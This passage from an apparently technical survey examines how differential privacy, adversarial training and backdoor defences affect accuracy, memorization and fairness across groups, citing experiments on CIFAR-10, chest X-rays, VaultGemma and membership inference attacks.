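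Datasets in which people have labelled the subpopulations by hand provide good evidence for the long tail. Feldman describes follow-up experiments with Chiyuan Zhang on several image benchmarks, in which removing examples with memorized labels from training significantly lowered test accuracy. They also found many unusual test images that a network got right mainly because one similar image was in the training set, which supports the claim that memorizing one example helps with others. Carlini and colleagues had found that the images private networks get wrong, but ordinary networks get right, are mostly outliers or unusual examples. Private training therefore reduces accuracy most on rare kinds of cases, and often on small groups of people.

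Arpit and colleagues found that some ways of restraining training made a network less able to memorize random labels without making it much less accurate on real ones. This seems to suggest that accuracy doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all the restrained networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test images, so they were still memorizing. The two methods that did reduce the fit to real labels also lowered test accuracy.

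The premise that other examples don't reveal the label is the easiest to make false. A network that has already learned from millions of other images may recognise an unusual X-ray without having trained on it. The theorem doesn't rule out avoiding the loss of accuracy this way, because it concerns a learner that starts with only the private data and some general assumptions.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that some tasks require memorizing whole records, which reveals more than memorizing labels. In one task, each class fixes the values of some binary features and leaves the rest random. If a class has only one training example, the learner can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to store nearly all of that example's features to recognise the next one. With n examples of d features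 each, any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store on the order of n × d bits of information about its training data, much of it irrelevant to the task.

The proof assumes that knowing one class reveals nothing about another, which is a big simplification for images or text. Brown and colleagues think a weaker result would hold without this assumption. They also show that for some of their tasks, the amount a learner has to store falls as the dataset grows. The theorem concerns how much information a model holds and doesn't establish whether an attacker could extract it efficiently, although simple attacks did recover training examples from small networks in their experiments.

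### A limit on DP-SGD itself

These theorems apply to every learner. In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk proved a limit that applies to DP-SGD under the usual assumption that the attacker sees every noisy update. They consider one pass through the data in M steps, so each record contributes to exactly one update. Without that record's contribution, the updates contain only noise in the relevant direction, and the largest of M noise values is typically around σC√(2 ln M). A contribution of size C stands out if it is larger than this. Good privacy therefore requires

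σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

For CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch, M is 390 and the floor on the noise is 0.29. With less noise than that, some attacker can achieve false positive and false negative rates that add up to at most 56%, whereas guessing gives 100%. The floor falls very slowly as datasets grow, and is still 0.17 for 5.8 billion images with 256 per batch.

Ertan and van Dijk then trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with noise exactly at the floor. After ten passes through the data, its accuracy was 40.4%, compared with 80.1% without privacy. In a text classification task, accuracy fell less, from 91.4% to 82.6% after 25 passes. The CIFAR-10 result exaggerates the necessary loss because they tuned most of the training settings without noise and used small batches. Earlier work with large batches, which Rao and colleagues use as their baseline, reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. In terms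 of the privacy budget, the theorem shows only that noise below the floor is incompatible with an ε much smaller than 1.

The privacy loss that researchers can prove also depends on what they assume the attacker sees. A hospital that publishes only the finished network, for example, hides the intermediate updates. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) describes research in which the proven privacy loss stops growing with the number of steps once the updates are hidden, whereas under standard accounting it keeps growing without limit. If such proofs could cover large neural networks, developers could add less noise for the same ε. Some of today's accuracy loss may therefore come from how researchers prove privacy rather than from privacy itself.

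### Accuracy lost on photographs

The same large-batch work on CIFAR-10 shows that private training loses less accuracy as ε increases. Its networks, trained from scratch, scored 56.4% at ε = 1, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8. The same architecture scores over 95% without privacy.

The accuracy loss on ImageNet is much larger. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) lists 39.2% as the best accuracy for a network trained from scratch at ε = 8, achieved by Sander and colleagues in 2023. The paper's own method, which updates only the weights with the strongest signal at each step, reached 38.1% without extensive tuning. The best model trained without privacy scores 91.0%, though such models have stronger architectures and often use more data.

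Newer work has improved the methods without approaching that record. In August 2026, *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* compared three ways of turning noisy gradients into updates, using the same network, data and budget. At ε = 8, a private version of the Adam optimizer scored 18.6%, DP-SGD scored 24.6% and the new method scored 27.3%. Hudişteanu and colleagues cite a DP-SGD result of 32.4% for the same architecture and ε, about eight points higher than DP-SGD scored in the August comparison. Such large differences between training methods and settings show that much of the loss at ε = 8 is avoidable, as the long-tail argument would suggest.

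### Pretraining on other data

The most effective remedy so far is to pretrain a network on data that needs no protection and use the private records only to adapt it. Such a network already recognises shapes and textures, so it has less to learn from noisy gradients. Hudişteanu and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-pretrained network at ε = 8. It scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% without privacy, and 83.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.5%.

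For X-rays, the choice of pretraining data strongly affects the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues trained the same architecture from five starting points on five chest X-ray datasets (*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, 2026). The table gives the AUC averaged over the datasets.

| Starting point | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε ≤ 1 |
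|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Labelled photographs | 84.6% | 66.8% |
| Unlabelled photographs | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays, with private pretraining | 84.4% | 77.2% |

Pretraining on X-rays instead of labelled photographs added less than three points without privacy, but more than 15 at ε ≤ 1. The advantage was largest, at 31 points, on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. Networks that started from random weights did little better than guessing when trained with privacy, but they also did poorly without it, so privacy isn't the only reason for their low scores.

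The best starting point was pretrained on 153,255 X-rays from another hospital's patients, and the ε in the table doesn't protect them. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini raised this problem, among others, in a 2024 position paper. Researchers often call data "public" because anyone can download it, even though it may contain personal details that people never agreed to share. If a network memorizes such details during pretraining, later private training on other records doesn't remove them, so a developer who calls the network private is describing only the last stage of training.

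Private pretraining extends the guarantee to the earlier patients, so both groups are protected. In the X-ray study, it lowered the AUC at ε ≤ 1 by about five points, to 77.2%, which was still higher than with pretraining on photographs.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also doubted that the usual benchmarks measure progress on tasks where privacy matters. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain photographs of everyday objects, so pretraining on one is unusually good preparation for the other. Mokhtari and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, tested this concern on chest X-rays from CheXpert and on EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease.

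In earlier work, five techniques together raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7%. On medical images, only one, rescaling a network's internal signals, helped fairly consistently. Training on several altered copies of each image at once usually helped on CheXpert but mostly hurt on EyePACS. Larger batches also helped on CheXpert but not on EyePACS, which has about a sixth as many training images. A developer who chooses a method by its CIFAR-10 accuracy could therefore pick the wrong one for medical images.

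Public data doesn't always help, and it helps least when it looks nothing like the private records. At ε = 1, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its AUC was 78.5% on CheXpert and about 70% on EyePACS. This contrast is weaker evidence than the tests of individual techniques, because accuracy and AUC are different measures and the medical tasks are harder even without privacy. On EyePACS, the same network had an AUC of 80.8% at ε = 8, less than three points below its 83.6% without privacy but more than 14 points below the best published non-private model, which reaches 95.1%. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that when they trained only a final linear layer on CheXpert at ε = 1, features designed by hand did better than features from networks pretrained on photographs or web images.

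### Private language models

Privacy changes the best use of data and computing power, and this is clearest in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They then fitted a function that predicts the loss for other combinations of model size, number of training steps, and ratio of noise to batch size.

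For a given amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Developers of ordinary models use about 20 training tokens per parameter, while a good private model with ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. Larger batches are usually a better use of computation than more parameters, which fits the two-weight example, where larger batches reduced the noise and extra weights added to it.

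More computation also eventually stops helping. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which is enough for a model of 114 million parameters. Further progress needs more records or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that making the best use of a billion parameters might require data from a billion people, with ε around 10. The noise still strongly affected training even at ε = 1,000, where differential privacy gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, which is another sign that DP-SGD loses more accuracy than differential privacy requires.

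Google used this work to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, privately from the start. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, and each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2, with δ below about 10⁻¹⁰. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares the model with an ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
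|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's scores are closer to those of the 2019 model than to Gemma 3's. Besides being trained privately, VaultGemma differs from Gemma 3 in using Gemma 2's training data and older recipe, and shorter sequences that leave room for larger batches. The 28.5-point gap on TriviaQA therefore doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. A large gap is still expected under the long-tail argument, because trivia questions often depend on facts that appear in few documents.

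The team also tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training text. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly. They detected no memorized passages, while all the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some.

### Private training and false statements

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (September 2026) showed that private models that haven't learned a rare fact often make something up instead of leaving the fact out. The researchers had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, split the text into single claims, and used another model to check each claim against the real article.

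About 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims about science topics were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. Gemma 2 trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and scored 50.3% on science and 49.4% on AI, so the data can't explain the difference. However, Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma. On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training data predated the articles.

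The effect was smaller when only fine-tuning was private. A six-billion-parameter model got 32.9% of its claims about AI topics right before fine-tuning on the articles and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it got 33.8% right with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, so private fine-tuning taught it little or nothing about these topics, though it didn't noticeably damage what the model already knew. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text, but they often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims.

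Ramesh and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Private training spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. They also trained small models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without privacy, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With privacy at ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Differential privacy allows a model to learn something so common, so the failure comes from DP-SGD and the small scale of the experiment. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could get private models to respond "I don't know" to questions they can't answer.

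### Guarantees that protect less

The reported accuracy of some methods is much better at the same ε because they protect less of each record. Label differential privacy, for example, treats the inputs as public and protects only the labels. It needs less noise than DP-SGD and can suit a survey where the list of participants is public but their answers are private.

In July 2026, Rao and colleagues proposed the reverse, protecting the inputs while leaving the labels public. They argue that an X-ray can identify a person, while diagnoses may already be available in public registries. During training, their method adds noise to the network's class probabilities instead of to the gradients. On CIFAR-10 it scored 83.0% at ε = 1, against 56.4% for DP-SGD. They acknowledge that DP-SGD gives the stronger guarantee, so the higher accuracy does not help a hospital that must keep its diagnoses secret.

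There is also reason to doubt that the guarantee covers the inputs. According to the privacy analysis, computing the gradient can't leak anything more once the class probabilities are noisy, because it uses only those noisy values. But the gradient for a network's weights also depends on its inputs. In a single-layer network, the gradient for each weight is the output error multiplied by the value of the corresponding pixel, so the original X-ray enters the update directly. Unless the proof limits that leak in some other way, the stated ε does not hold for the trained network, and the accuracy figures do not show that private training now loses less accuracy.

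### Why a small ε for one record may not protect a person

Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. CheXpert contains 224,316 X-rays of 64,540 patients, about 3.5 per patient. If each image is protected at ε = 1, a patient with ten images is guaranteed only ε = 10, so her presence in the dataset can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 22,000 instead of 2.7. The patients whom Knolle and colleagues could identify despite a strict privacy budget were in this position.

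VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, each counted as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which allows their inclusion to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of 1.2 million. Someone whose address appears on many different websites has even less formal protection, although the test for memorized text found none.

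A developer can instead count everything from one person as a single record and clip that person's combined gradient. McKenna and colleagues note that models trained on user data may need this per-person guarantee. Training is harder because there are fewer records. With CheXpert, the number falls from 224,316 to 64,540, which makes the loss due to privacy about 3.5 times as large in the formula for convex problems.

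Even a privacy guarantee for each person covers only what the network learns from that person's own data. If the network learns from other patients that a certain faint shadow indicates a disease, anyone who has a patient's X-ray can use the network to diagnose her, whether or not she was in the training set.

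## What robustness, privacy and backdoor defences do to fairness

Private training often reduces accuracy most for small groups of people. Adversarial training and backdoor defences can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

### Gaps between classes and gaps between groups of people

Many papers on "robust fairness" compare classes, such as cats and cars, instead of demographic groups. A class is what the network predicts, while members of a demographic group can belong to any class. Suppose an X-ray network correctly classifies 95% of healthy patients and 80% of ill ones, among both men and women. The gap between the classes is 15 points, but the network satisfies equalized odds. Another network might correctly classify 90% of men and 70% of women, whether they are ill or healthy. If men and women are ill equally often, this network has no class gap, but its accuracy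 is 20 points lower for women.

A class gap can still make accuracy unequal between groups with different base rates. If half of group A and 30% of group B are ill, the network with the 15-point class gap correctly classifies 87.5% of group A and 90.5% of group B.

### Unequal losses from adversarial training

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same architecture with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The table shows the two hardest and the two easiest classes, with robust accuracy measured under an attack at ρ = 8/255.

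| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The ordinary network had no robust accuracy in any class. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats and only 4.3 for cars, yet cats gained the least robustness. The same pattern appeared on SVHN, in a larger architecture and with randomized smoothing. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found gaps between classes across many datasets, architectures and training settings, and attributed them partly to classes that share similar features.

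These experiments are weak evidence about demographic groups. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but they tested only photographs of objects and digits.

### Why robustness and equal error rates can conflict

Making a network more robust can widen the gap between classes, and closing that gap can make the network less robust, as a simple example shows. Suppose a network diagnoses patients, half of whom are ill, from one measurement. The measurement averages 0 in healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 in ill patients, with a standard deviation of 2. The network classifies everyone above a threshold as ill, and an attacker can shift each measurement by 1.

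| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Healthy patients misdiagnosed | Ill patients misdiagnosed | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| Lowest clean error | 2.22 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Lowest error under attack | 2.66 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The attacker's shift is one standard deviation for healthy patients but only half of one for ill patients. The best defence is therefore to move the threshold away from the healthy patients, which misses more of the ill ones, who were already harder to diagnose. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens for Gaussian classes of equal size and unequal spread.

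*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves the reverse effect, that fairness can reduce robustness. Within limits on the spread and the attack, the most accurate threshold lies between the robust threshold and the fair one, which gives equal error rates. Of all the thresholds between the two averages, the fair one is also closest to the inputs on average, so more inputs lie within an attacker's reach.

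More data would not remove this conflict, because the calculation already assumes that the developer knows both distributions. An additional measurement that separated the classes better could remove most of it. In the proof, Tran and colleagues treat the class as the sensitive attribute, so this result is also about classes. They also trained networks to predict age from photographs of faces, with a penalty for unequal loss between groups. In their illustration, an attack changed the fair network's answers but not the ordinary network's. They report the same tendency across several vision tasks and architectures.

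### What class imbalance adds

Classes can also differ in how common they are. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses Gaussian classes with the same spread but different frequencies. It splits the effect of robustness into a loss of accuracy for both classes and an extra accuracy gap between them caused by the imbalance.

One of their examples has four strong features and 48 faint ones, much like the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. If one class is R times as common as the other, the error rates are

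rare class: Φ( −s + ln R / (2t) )

common class: Φ( −s − ln R / (2t) )

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. The number s is the distance from each class average to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations along the direction the classifier uses. The number t is the same distance under attack, for a classifier trained to withstand it. An ordinary classifier uses all 52 features and ignores the attack, so s and t are both 4. The robust classifier can't use the faint features, which reduces s to 2, and the attack reduces t to 0.5. The table gives the resulting error rates on clean data.

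| Classifier | Equally common classes, either class | R = 7.4, common class | R = 7.4, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.003% | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| Robust | 2.3% | 0.003% | 50% |

When the two classes are equally common, making the classifier robust raises its error on each to 2.3%. When one class is rarer, the attack removes so much of the difference between them that the robust classifier relies mostly on which is more common. It then classifies the common class correctly almost every time but misclassifies half of the rare class.

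This loss exists even with unlimited data, but it depends on the shape of the distribution. Hu, Wu and colleagues prove that robustness can instead narrow the gap for Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values far more often than bell curves do. If the imbalance is large enough, both the ordinary and the robust classifier assign every input to the common class.

In their experiments on MNIST, the extra gap grew as the classes became more unequal in size. But on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, the gap almost vanished at ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, because even ordinary training got almost none of the rare class right. So it is unclear how well the Gaussian analysis applies to photographs.

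### Narrowing the gap between classes

Xu and colleagues propose a fix called Fair Robust Learning. During training, the developer measures each class's errors on held-out images. Classes with too many errors on clean images get more weight, and those with too much boundary error get a larger perturbation radius, up to 16/255.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy, average | Robust accuracy, worst class |
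|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Fair Robust Learning | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 90.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| SVHN, Fair Robust Learning | 92.3% | 87.2% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst class gained 13 points of robust accuracy while average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On SVHN, every figure improved with the same data and architecture. Much of the class gap therefore came from the training method. The remaining gap could have any of the three causes.

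Simpler repairs reduce overall performance more. On CIFAR-10, a standard fairness method that only gives more weight to the worst class lowered average clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised that class's robust accuracy by less than 3 points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* also found that adjusting class weights reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

*GF-Score* (2026) lists more recent repairs, including a 2025 method called class-optimal distribution adversarial training. The paper also introduces a certified robustness measure for each class that requires no attacks or retraining. This measure audits a model without changing its accuracy, but it doesn't narrow the gap between classes.

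### How clipping and noise affect small groups

DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for small groups because the noise it adds is large relative to their few gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST. They cut the number of eights in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit.

| Training | Accuracy on eights |
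|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (ε = 6.23) | 77% |

Accuracy on twos fell only from 99% to 98% under the full private method. An average batch of 256 images contains about 28 twos but only two or three eights. With each gradient clipped to length 1, the eights can move the sum by only two or three, while the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 0.8 for every weight. The researchers suggest that the eights' large gradients can outweigh the noise if they aren't clipped. When no noise is added, even short gradients can keep improving the parts of the network that other digits don't affect.

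They found the same tendency with groups of people. Private training on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces made a network that classified faces by gender lose more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. It also made a network that judged whether tweets were positive or negative lose more accuracy on tweets in African-American English. Across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour, private training tended to reduce accuracy most on the faces where the ordinary network was already least accurate.

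Factors other than group size also affect how much accuracy a group loses under private training. In a test on animal and plant photographs, the private network did well on reptiles, although the training set contained relatively few of them. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, divided the celebrity photographs in CelebA into groups in two ways, with similar group sizes across the two divisions. Private training greatly reduced accuracy for the small groups in one division but not in the other.

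The evidence suggests that the accuracy loss on eights comes from DP-SGD and the limited number of eights. Differential privacy itself does not require the loss, because 500 images together can still have a very large influence on the model at ε = 6.23. Larger batches also narrowed the gap, although they raised ε because the noise level stayed the same.

Developers can't simply add the usual fairness methods to DP-SGD. If a training set has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, each group B record needs nine times the weight of a group A record for the groups to count equally. If the developer applies these weights after clipping, a group B record can move the gradient sum nine times as far as the noise was meant to hide. If the developer clips after weighting, long gradients lose the extra weight.

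*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) tries to keep private training from reducing accuracy more for some groups than for others. A network that meets this goal can still be unfair, because if every group loses the same amount of accuracy, any gap that existed without privacy remains.

### When privacy requires unfairness

Some unfairness is unavoidable for very rare groups when ε is very small. Sanyal and colleagues extend the long-tail argument by proving a limit on how well a private network can learn a rare subpopulation. They assume, as in Feldman's model, that other subpopulations give no information about its label. If δ is small enough and two labels are equally likely, the network mislabels a subpopulation more than a sixth of the time when the training data contains fewer than about 0.69/ε examples of it.

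At ε = 0.1, the limit applies to kinds of illness with fewer than six X-rays. If 5% of a hospital's patients have such illnesses, a private network misdiagnoses at least 17% of those patients. Its overall error could still be below 1%, because it could be right about everyone else. With enough X-rays of each illness, the limit would no longer apply. At ε = 1, 0.69/ε is already less than one X-ray, so the theorem doesn't explain a loss of accuracy on 500 eights at ε = 6.23.

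A very private network can be fair simply because it is inaccurate for everyone. Sanyal and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 at the lowest values of ε, where the accuracy gap was small. Among networks with at least 75% overall accuracy, stronger privacy meant a larger gap.

A much-cited impossibility result by Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, states that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal false positive and false negative rates across two groups, even for a learner that knows the whole population. The result is narrow because it concerns pure differential privacy, which means δ = 0. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, also found a gap in the proof, which needs a population in which a certain classifier has different true positive rates for the two groups. In the proof's example,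 both rates are 100%.

Agarwal then proves a stronger theorem with a different argument. If a purely private procedure has a nonzero chance of producing a certain classifier for one population, it also has a nonzero chance of producing it for any slightly different population, because the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of e^ε. A chain of small changes connects any two populations, so the procedure could produce this classifier for all of them. If the procedure guarantees fairness, the classifier must therefore be fair in every population.

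Only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer meets that condition, even if small differences between the groups' error rates are allowed. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects one kind of applicant from group A and accepts another kind from group B. In a population where nearly all of those group A applicants would repay their loans and nearly all of those group B applicants would not, the classifier is very unfair.

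The theorem does not apply if the procedure is allowed even a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an unfair classifier, if δ is above zero, as it is for DP-SGD, or if the procedure only has to work for realistic populations. Cummings and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that is private, keeps its accuracy and is approximately fair with high probability. The impossibility result therefore has little bearing on the networks that developers train in practice.

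### How much privacy can change fairness

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove an upper limit on the change. For each group, the difference in fairness between a private model and the best non-private one is, with high probability, at most

c · √p / (nε)

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of records. The argument has two parts. The noise moves the model's parameters by a distance that is at most of order √p/(nε). A move of that size can change the answer only for people whose margin is small, meaning that the model was nearly undecided about them. The constant c is therefore smaller when the model is confident about most members of every group.

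With logistic regression at ε = 1, privacy can change the equalized odds measure by at most 9.8 percentage points on CelebA, which has about 182,000 training records, and by at most 0.3 points on census data with 1.5 million. The changes in experiments were smaller than these limits but shrank in a similar way as the number of training records and ε grew. For these models, the unfairness caused by privacy is due to the limited amount of data.

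The proof assumes a convex problem with a single best model, which excludes most neural networks. Even if the formula applied to the MNIST network with 431,000 weights, √p/(nε) would be more than 50 times as large as in the CelebA example. The limit would probably exceed 100 points, so it would not exclude any possible result. The theorem also compares the private model only with the non-private one, which may itself be unfair.

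Small neural networks can be private and much fairer with little loss of accuracy on some tasks. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. Pannekoek and Spigler's fairness method penalizes violations of demographic parity.

| Network | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
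| Ordinary | 84.1% | 13.1 points |
| Fair | 79.3% | 5.7 points |
| Private (ε = 0.1) | 84.0% | 13.6 points |
| Private and fair (ε = 0.1) | 83.0% | 4.8 points |

The private and fair network was only 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Watson writes that combining privacy and fairness reduced accuracy the most, but in the table the fair network without privacy was less accurate. Removing the privacy requirement can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so that network's larger drop in accuracy must come from its training or settings. Privacy alone barely changed the gap here. The Adult dataset has few features and large groups, so the result may not hold for X-rays.

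### Fairness constraints and membership inference

Making a network fairer can reduce the privacy of the people it is meant to help. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared leakage under membership inference attacks between ordinary models and models trained for group fairness, such as equalized odds. The models trained for fairness leaked significantly more about disadvantaged groups, and the increase was larger when the training data were more biased.

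A fairness constraint changes how much each training record influences the model. If a small group has a low true positive rate, the model has to diagnose more of the group's ill members correctly. With thousands of such patients, the model might find a pattern that also holds for new ones. With only 20, it may have to memorize individual records, which makes those patients easier to identify. If this explanation is right, the extra leakage comes from having limited data, which fits the finding that more biased data make it worse.

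*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (July 2026) found that the effect of fairness methods on privacy risk depends on the method. Membership inference succeeded more often against minorities on every dataset tested. Some fairness methods reduced this risk for particular groups, while others raised it for some groups and lowered it for others, so a fairness constraint does not necessarily increase leakage. Differential privacy reliably reduced the risk, but it could severely reduce accuracy for small groups, which may undo what the fairness method achieved.

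### When backdoor defences remove minority records

Many backdoor defences discard training examples that look unusual, and records from a small group often do. Suppose a feature averages about 0 among 950 majority patients and about 5 among 50 minority patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A filter that removes the 5% of records farthest from the overall average discards about 48 of the 50 minority patients, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

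*Like Oil and Water* (2025) measured the effect on fairness of EPIc, a poisoning defence that drops training examples whose gradients resemble those of few other examples. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land and water birds, some on backgrounds where they rarely appear. EPIc removed nearly all the poisoned images, but also a larger share of the images with rare combinations of bird and background than of those with common ones. Accuracy on the worst-off group was up to almost 40 points lower than with methods designed to protect such groups.

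A loss of this size can be hard to see in overall accuracy. If the group makes up 5% of the test set, a 40-point loss in its accuracy lowers the average by only two points. Published tests of backdoor defences that report only clean accuracy, or omit even that, therefore provide little evidence about fairness.

Other ways of identifying suspicious examples carry the same risk. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) looks for examples whose loss changes unusually during training, then removes them and retrains the network. The paper acknowledges that the loss may also be unstable for classes with few examples, so the defence may remove those examples too.

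One correction is to look for outliers within each group. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) compares each record only with others that share its class and sensitive attribute. The method removes sets of records that might be poisoned, retrains, and checks whether accuracy and fairness both improve on clean validation data. In the example with 1,000 patients, removing the 5% most unusual records in each group would discard only two or three minority patients.

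This correction requires the developer to know everyone's group and to have clean records from each group. Small groups are also easier to poison. If an attacker adds 50 similar records to a group of 50, the poisoned records no longer look unusual within it. The paper's validation check may still catch them, but with few clean records from that group, it is hard to tell a real improvement from chance.

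More clean data can also reduce the accuracy lost to defences that repair a network after training. *TARE* (October 2026) applies the same defence to a poisoned network and an otherwise identical clean one. In one comparison over 11 runs, the defence lowered the clean network's accuracy by about two points. The poisoned network lost 0.4 points more, a difference within the margin of error. In a separate test of a method that combines pruning with fine-tuning, the accuracy loss fell steadily to zero as the defender got more clean data.

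That loss therefore came from limited data, not from removing the backdoor. These figures are averages over all test images. Even when a defender has enough clean data to bring the average loss to zero, that data may contain very few minority records, so accuracy for those groups could take longer to recover.

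## How robustness, privacy and backdoor defences affect one another

Researchers have mostly designed and tested robustness methods, privacy methods and defences against backdoors separately, and one may weaken another when a developer combines them. For example, adversarial training increases the influence of each training image on the model, while DP-SGD limits it. Both can change how easily a network learns a hidden trigger.

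### Why robust networks can leak more about their training data

Adversarial training makes a network confident in a small region around each training image, but often not around new images. An attacker can therefore alter an image slightly and check whether the network stays confident. If it does, the image was probably in the training data.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 8/255. The membership advantage in the table is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 100. The last row shows the variant that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images.

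| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 14.9 |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 51.3 |
| Adversarial, disagreement penalty | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 34.2 |

The two robust networks withstand attacks on test images equally well, but the one with the penalty leaks much less. Almost half of the extra leakage was therefore unnecessary for that level of robustness.

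Leakage rose with the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. When Song and colleagues raised ρ from 2/255 to 8/255, the gap grew from 18 to 49 points and the attack's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.7%. All six defences they tested, including three with proofs of robustness, leaked more than ordinary training. The gap comes largely from having too few training images, so the synthetic images developers now use might reduce the leakage, but these experiments did not include them.

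The risk also differed between classes. An attack tailored to each class was right 90.6% of the time for cats and 68.9% for cars. Cats also fared worst under adversarial training in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

### Why robust training is harder with privacy

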